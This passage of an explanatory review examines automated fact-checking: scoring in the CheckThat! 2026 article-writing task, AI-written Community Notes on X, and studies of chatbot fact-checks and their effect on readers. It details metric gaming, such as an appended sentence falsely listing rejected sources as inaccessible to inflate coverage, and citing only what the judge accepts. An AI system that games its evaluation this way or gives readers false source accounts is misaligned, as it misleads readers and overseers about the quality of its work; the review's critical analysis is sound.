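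The end of the article also cites all the discarded documents, in a sentence that begins "The following sources were consulted but could not be accessed". This is false for any document that the software opened and rejected as irrelevant. The software may also reject a document by mistake, because the program that estimates relevance reads only about the first 200 words. It could discard a long report whose decisive paragraph comes later, and the article would then list the most important source as inaccessible.

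Truong and Tian acknowledge that they added the sentence to improve citation recall and coverage, and that it does not reflect real use of the documents. The sentence raises coverage because that metric counts any cited address.

Suppose an article has nine cited sentences, three of which pass the citation test, and cites six of its eight documents. Its citation precision and recall are both 0.333, and its coverage is 0.75. Adding a sentence that cites the other two documents raises coverage to 1. Even if the new sentence fails the test, precision and recall drop only to 0.300. If entailment stays the same, the final score rises by (0.25 − 0.033 − 0.033) / 4, or about 0.046, which is more than the 0.036 gap between the best and worst teams on entailment.

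DS@GT's final score was 0.428, which was 0.156 higher than the baseline's 0.272. Higher coverage contributed (0.902 − 0.329) / 4 = 0.143, or about 92% of the gain. Entailment was slightly lower than the baseline's. Some of the extra coverage came from selecting sentences from nearly every document, which made the evidence available to the model. Truong and Tian did not test how much the appended sentence added by itself.

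Supplying the verdict to the system raised its final score on 200 development claims from 0.313 to 0.430, mostly by improving the citation scores. The researchers suggest that a model may cite more accurately when it doesn't also have to work out the conclusion, but they did not test this explanation.

Entailment rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. Knowing the verdict should have made a larger difference if entailment were a good measure of the argument. The model may have inferred the right verdict from the evidence in many cases, but the paper does not report how often. An article that reaches the wrong conclusion may also lose very little, because the conclusion occupies only one or two of the chunks that the scorer compares.

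### A planned article in eighth place

SourceMinds, the system by Hasan and colleagues, was designed to do more of what fact-checkers ask for. It uses Qwen2.5-32B, an open model several times the size of the one in DS@GT's system, in separate steps:

1. A search program selects ten short passages, with no more than two from any document.
2. The model writes a plan that states how it interprets the claim, the main reason for the verdict, three to six supporting points with exact quotations, and any caveats.
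3. It turns the plan into an article of 250 to 450 words. If the evidence conflicts with the supplied verdict, the instructions tell it to explain the conflict instead of defending the verdict.
4. If the draft has too few citations, or a substantial factual sentence has none, the model revises it.
5. An entailment classifier adds missing citations and removes redundant ones, while another check deletes addresses that were not among the supplied documents.

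The instruction about conflicting evidence addresses the serious risk that a model given the wrong verdict will invent reasons for it. None of the four scores rewards a system for recognising that the evidence conflicts with the verdict. Doing so could lower the entailment score, because the human-written article argues for the supplied verdict.

SourceMinds beat both the baseline and UTS on both citation scores, even though UTS had checked its sentences with the same model the scorer uses. SourceMinds came eighth mainly because its coverage was only 0.394, which means it covered about three of a typical claim's eight documents. Three well-chosen sources may be enough for a 350-word article, but the other five count as omissions in the score.

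Adding the sentence that DS@GT used would have largely solved this problem. Raising SourceMinds's coverage from 0.394 to 1 would add 0.15 to its final score. If each article had ten cited sentences and the added one failed the citation test, lower precision and recall would reduce the final score by about 0.015. Without any improvement to the articles, SourceMinds would then score roughly 0.465, enough for third place on the published leaderboard.

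Length also affected the score of SourceMinds, and might seem to explain why its 0.245 was the lowest of the three systems described here. By the earlier calculation, a 350-word article can reach only about 0.58 on entailment if each of its chunks matches one chunk of an average-length reference.

But the UTS articles were probably just as short. With about eight documents per claim, the UTS template produces about ten sentences, or 250 words if sentences average 25 words. UTS still scored 0.341 on entailment, while DS@GT, whose output limit allowed about 750 words, scored 0.295. Short articles lose marks for what they leave out, but that does not explain why SourceMinds scored so much lower than UTS.

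The UTS system probably scored higher than SourceMinds partly because it copied sentences from the evidence, while SourceMinds put the evidence into its own words. Published fact-checks often quote their sources or repeat them closely, so copied text has a good chance of matching part of the reference article. Hasan and colleagues attribute SourceMinds's low score to reasoning that did not match the human writer's. That may be partly right, but UTS's articles scored higher with almost no reasoning. Having SourceMinds write articles from the same plans at 350 and 2,000 words would help separate the effect of length from the other factors.

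### How the winner may have done it

Outsider does not seem to have published a description of its system. Its citation precision and recall were both 0.671, more than twice those of UTS, but its coverage was only 0.563. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that it left out citations the judge would reject. They did not try this during the competition.

The scoring formula makes it worthwhile. Suppose that the judge would accept a citation to a share *s* of the documents, and that each cited sentence has one source. A system that cites every document gets *s* for precision, *s* for recall and 1 for coverage. One that keeps only the accepted citations gets 1 for precision, 1 for recall and *s* for coverage. Their contributions to the final score are:

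citing every document = (2s + 1) / 4

keeping only accepted citations = (2 + s) / 4

The second is higher by (1 − s) / 4 whenever the judge rejects a citation. If *s* were 0.3, close to UTS's result, leaving out the rejected citations would add 0.175 and raise UTS's final score from 0.484 to about 0.66, well above Outsider's 0.546. This assumes that entailment stayed the same and that each article had at least one acceptable citation, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

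Removing sentences that their sources do not support improves an article, but relying on a judge that rejects so many copied sentences would also remove sound evidence. The system could instead keep a rejected sentence and delete only its citation, which would protect the score but leave readers without a source.

Outsider may also have been better at finding passages that support its sentences. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) lists a "team-outsider" in second place in another of that year's tasks, finding the scientific paper behind a social media post. If this was the same team, better searching could explain some of the difference. It would not necessarily have produced better articles, since Outsider's entailment score was below the baseline's.

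### What the organisers intended

Automatic scoring made the competition possible. The eleven entries had 1,158 articles each, or 12,738 in total, and a fact-checker who took 15 minutes per article would need more than 3,000 hours to rate them all. By comparison, Galat and Rizoiu could run their system on the whole test set in about five hours with one graphics card. Truong and Tian also point out that automatic evaluation allows comparisons between many systems.

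Struß and colleagues chose mostly reference-free measures to assess how useful a system would be to fact-checkers, rather than how closely its articles resembled published ones. This was a reasonable response to the single-reference problem. Measuring coverage is also partly justified, because the supplied documents are pages that the human fact-checker consulted and linked to. But the human writer had 2,000 words in which to use them, and some of the links lead only to the post in which the claim appeared.

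The official definition of coverage is also stricter than the one teams encountered. CheckThat! Lab defines coverage as the proportion of the evidence that an article cites *correctly*. According to Hasan and colleagues and Galat and Rizoiu, the program counts every supplied address that appears in a citation, whether or not the source supports the sentence. Under the stricter definition, a list of inaccessible sources would probably earn nothing. UTS cites one document per sentence, so its coverage would fall to about 0.30 and its final score to about 0.31.

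This correction would remove the easiest way to raise the score, but the citation judge would still reject copied sentences, and a system could still gain by citing only what the judge accepts. The program would also check each cited sentence separately, so it would not detect that the library article never explains why visits fell.

The organisers had planned a second ranking that might have revealed some of this. Struß and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that a model judge would compare pairs of articles for writing quality. The results would determine each team's rating under Elo, a chess system in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. The mean of the automatic scores would remain the primary measure, so winning these comparisons would not change a team's place on the main leaderboard.

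It is unclear whether the organisers ran this ranking. None of the three teams reports a result from it, but this is weak evidence because their papers were due by 28 May, two weeks after the main leaderboard appeared, and the organisers' full overview was not due until July, according to the timetable in CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF 2026* (2025). Model judges have biases, but one would probably rank a connected explanation above a series of unrelated sentences beginning "According to".

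### The models behind the entries

The competition provides much less evidence about how well current models can write fact-checks. DS@GT and SourceMinds used open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and UTS's unsuccessful drafts came from models of similar size. Stronger models were available that spring. The baseline also used a small model, GPT-5-mini, and gave it only the start of each long document. Truong and Tian suspect that their model had trouble combining evidence and following the citation format at the same time, and suggest trying one with 70 billion parameters.

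A stronger model would probably make fewer formatting mistakes and write better arguments, but better arguments might not raise the final score much. Suppose a system matched the competition's best entailment score and the winner's citation precision and recall, and cited three of eight documents. Its final score would be (0.364 + 0.671 + 0.671 + 0.375) / 4, or 0.520. It would still have lost to Outsider, whose articles matched the human-written ones less closely but cited more of the documents.

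## AI-written fact-checks in use and their effect on readers

On the social network X, AI systems already write Community Notes, which are short fact-checks that appear beneath posts that may mislead people. Volunteers rate each note before X shows it to everyone, and by March 2026 they had rated AI-written notes about 1.7 million times. No study of full fact-check articles has nearly as many human judgments. But according to X's instructions for developers, a note can have only 280 characters and must link to a source, so it is closer to a justification than to an article.

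### How a note reaches readers

Volunteers can write a note about any post. AI writers, which X has allowed since September 2025, choose from lists of posts that users have questioned by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain the rules of the programme, which they help to run. A new AI writer has to pass automatic checks on its latest 50 notes. At least 95% must have working links and at least 98% must be free of abuse. A classifier also has to predict that enough of them address the post's claims without giving an opinion. None of these checks directly tests whether a note is true.

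Contributors then rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's software looks for patterns in all the ratings, using roughly this equation:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose 45 of 60 raters call a note helpful, but all 45 lean left and the other 15 lean right. The raters' viewpoints explain most of that support, so the note's own helpfulness score stays low. A note that 20 of 30 left-leaning raters and 20 of 30 right-leaning raters call helpful has fewer supporters but gets a higher score. X shows a note publicly once its score passes a threshold, which in practice takes at least ten ratings.

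AI writers whose notes are rated better may submit more of them. X calculates a writer's score by subtracting the number of notes rated not helpful from the number rated helpful and dividing by the total. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. In June 2026, X's own AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed publicly.

### AI-written and human notes compared

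Studies disagree about whether X shows AI-written or human-written Community Notes at a higher rate. In the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones.

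The choice of posts probably explains much of the disagreement. Volunteers write about anything, including cryptocurrency scams and posts that few people see, while AI writers work only on posts that users have already questioned. Li and Bakker found that X had shown human notes on those same posts at twice the rate seen in R Street's data.

Li and Bakker's AI writer was also often late, because X released posts to it only after enough users had flagged them. Its notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. X's scoring pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, so Li and Bakker also compared individual ratings. Politically centrist raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme, especially on the right.

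The difference was small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of these comparisons, while the AI note got the higher rating in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

Raters can also give reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources in 58.2% of favourable ratings, against 51.2% for human notes, and called AI notes argumentative or biased less often. But in unfavourable ratings, they called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%).

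The AI notes' clearest weakness was that raters often thought the post did not need one. Raters gave this reason in 36.6% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer tended to treat jokes, satire and opinions as factual claims. R Street describes an AI note that correctly placed a public figure at a security conference in Germany, although the post was about the discussion there rather than the person's location. Sahnan's experts had expected models to miss this kind of difference between what people say and what they mean.

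### What helpfulness ratings leave out

Community Notes partly avoids the single-reference problem. Raters can judge several notes on the same post, so a note is not penalized merely for using different sources from a human-written one. By contrast, *GitSearch* (2026) uses a model to score each AI note against one human-written note that raters had found helpful.

The competition between AI-written and human-written notes on X is imperfect. Li and Bakker point out that a rater may learn something from one note and use it to judge the next. Also, 42% of the posts with a publicly shown note in June 2026 had only AI-written notes, with no human alternative.

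A helpful rating also does not establish that a note is true, since a rater can like a note without checking its source. Miller and colleagues cite 2024 research by Allen and others in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that research appeared before X admitted AI writers. The studies by Li and Bakker and by R Street both relied on contributors' ratings, so neither provides an expert assessment of AI notes' accuracy.

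*X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes several errors in AI-written notes. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note wrongly saying that a video of that month's "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. X never showed the note to the public, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted. Another AI note called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term as president, and raters rejected it.

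The incentives are similar to those in the CheckThat! competition, where UTS tested sentences with the scorer's own model. The Community Writer chooses among its drafts using models that predict helpful ratings, though people still make the final decision on X. It also deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Many are deleted before they can officially count as not helpful, so a low rate of "not helpful" notes is weak evidence that a system writes few bad ones.

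Helpfulness ratings also don't measure how many people saw the post before its note appeared. Earlier research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026) found that notes typically became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. AI may help reduce this delay, as the Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where both it and another writer had an undeleted note.

In February 2026, X began letting contributors rate and suggest changes to Community Notes drafted by Grok, which then revises them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes. The suggestions generally made the notes more helpful, and those that challenged the draft's main claim helped most. An editor who only polished the wording of an AI draft might therefore miss the most useful changes. However, X showed these notes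 less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone. De and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of ratings, and most of the notes concerned posts that had attracted no other notes.

### What fact-checking organisations do with AI

Professional fact-checkers have adopted AI quickly, but mainly to assist their work. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, published by its parent institute, Poynter, 53.3% of organisations had made AI tools part of their work in 2025. Only 5.1% did not use AI, down from 20% a year earlier. Translation was the second most common use, at 55.5%, after research. 73% expected AI to play a supporting role in three years' time, and the share expecting it to play a leading role fell from 12.9% to 5.8%.

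It is unclear whether any of these organisations publishes articles drafted by a model. Using AI for "writing or editing" could mean anything from correcting grammar to generating whole drafts. The survey names no organisation that publishes model-drafted fact-checks, and it does not report how such articles would be reviewed.

The answers about disclosure give a rough idea of how much AI is used in published fact-checks. Of 130 organisations, 40% said they tell readers when they have used AI significantly in producing a fact-check, and 4.6% said they do not. The question did not apply to 51.5%, presumably because most of them do not use AI that heavily. Significant use could also mean research or translation, so the 40% does not show how many organisations publish AI-written articles. Half of the organisations had formal guidelines for AI, up from 32% in 2024.

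Since February 2026, Full Fact's reporters have also asked several models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing their own article on it, to see what answer a member of the public might get. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors by versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Most concerned images or videos. Grok, for example, identified a fire near Glasgow Central Station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

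One error concerned Eluned Morgan's claim about free prescriptions in Wales. Grok wrongly answered that Reform UK had not said it would keep them.

Publishing a fact-check often helped chatbots answer correctly. Grok and one Gemini model later used Full Fact's articles to correctly identify an image of the Earth as AI-generated, while two other Gemini models kept calling it real. This suggests that some correct chatbot answers depend on journalists having already checked the claim.

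Full Fact reports 39 errors but not how many questions it asked, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said that its own website consistently debunked the same claims when Google repeated the test. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro also made several of the errors. OpenAI objected that giving a model a link to a social media post is different from giving it the image itself.

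### Asking Grok whether something is true

Many people now ask chatbots to fact-check claims. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected about 1.67 million English-language requests made on X between February and September 2025 for Grok or Perplexity to check a post. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, so even a very good chatbot could not have come close to 100% agreement.

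A later version of the research found a smaller gap. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that, on the 188 posts in that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok-3 is now an old model, and newer ones do much better on benchmarks when they can search the web, but no equally direct comparison exists for the answers people currently get on X.

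Wack and Warren studied questions to Grok from January and February 2026. They found that 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. By the standards of the fact-checkers whom Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed, most of these answers would be unusable even if the verdicts were right, because readers cannot repeat the check.

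Grok covers posts that Community Notes misses. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, only 3.3% had a publicly visible note. But Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked, whereas a Community Note appears to everyone who sees the post.

Grok may also draw people away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Zhou and Hou in which the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, compared with the earlier trend. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this suggests but does not prove that Grok caused the fall.

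Among the questioned posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Perplexity agreed with most of a sample of these verdicts, so Grok was probably not simply agreeing with every post. People who ask whether something is true therefore often need confirmation. Community Notes cannot give them this because X's rules prohibit publicly showing notes that call a post accurate. Contributors had written 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts.

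### Whether readers end up better informed

In an early experiment, DeVerna and colleagues tested ChatGPT 3.5 in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), which PNAS published in 2024. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, a representative sample of 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each party. Some people judged whether the headlines were accurate, and others said whether they would share them. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the headlines alone or with fact-checking information, which came from ChatGPT in some groups and from human fact-checkers in another.

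The main outcome was *discernment*, the difference between how much people believe true headlines and false ones. If people believe 60% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, their discernment is 20 percentage points. A fact-checker that makes them doubt all headlines equally might lower these figures to 45% and 25%. They would believe fewer false headlines, but their discernment would still be 20 points.

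ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%). Of the 20 true ones, it was unsure about 13, called 4 false and got 3 right. Its answers did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, while the human fact-checks did. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had called false, and more likely to believe false headlines it was unsure about. The finding about false headlines rests on at most two headlines, so it is much less certain than the overall result.

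Later experiments with better systems have had more encouraging results. Renault and colleagues showed chatbot fact-checks to 1,592 Americans, whose beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. However, Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they were told the chatbot was Grok. Naming Perplexity had no such effect, so readers' responses can depend on a chatbot's reputation as well as on what it writes.

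*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) let participants talk to a chatbot that could search the web, whereas DeVerna's participants saw screenshots of a chatbot's answers. Unlike the earlier study, it found that the chatbot helped people judge headlines. The paper suggests three reasons: its chatbot was set up for fact-checking and had web access, the headlines were all less than six months old, and people could ask as many questions as they liked. Since these conditions changed together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

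In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), a chatbot adapted its replies to each participant. These participants' beliefs moved 0.35 points towards the truth, compared with 0.10 in the control group. Adapting the message might help a correct fact-check persuade someone who would otherwise reject it, but it could also make an incorrect one more persuasive.

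These experiments measure whether a fact-check leaves people with more accurate beliefs, which citation scores and expert ratings do not measure. An article with perfect citations can still fail if readers misunderstand it or stop halfway through. But the experiments mostly used short answers about headlines, so they provide little evidence about full articles.

Readers' belief about a claim is also a poor test of an article's argument. Suppose an article wrongly says that the council never cut the library's opening hours. Readers who trust it will reject the campaigner's claim that the cut halved visits. They will be right about the claim, but they will have learned something false about the council. Someone who reads only the word "false" in the headline would also reach the right belief without learning about the burst pipe.

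The greater danger is a persuasive article with the wrong verdict. Both DeVerna's experiment and the 2026 one with the live chatbot found that a model's wrong verdicts significantly changed what people believed. Labels disclosing the use of AI may not offer much protection, since Bobek and colleagues cite work by Chae and Tewksbury in which knowing that AI was involved did not necessarily make a fact-check less persuasive to people. A clear explanation helps readers when the verdict is right, but could make them more confident in the mistake when it is wrong. A good average result can hide this harm. A system that corrects nine false beliefs and creates one new one still improves accuracy overall, but a fact-checking organisation would have to publish a correction for the article that misled readers.
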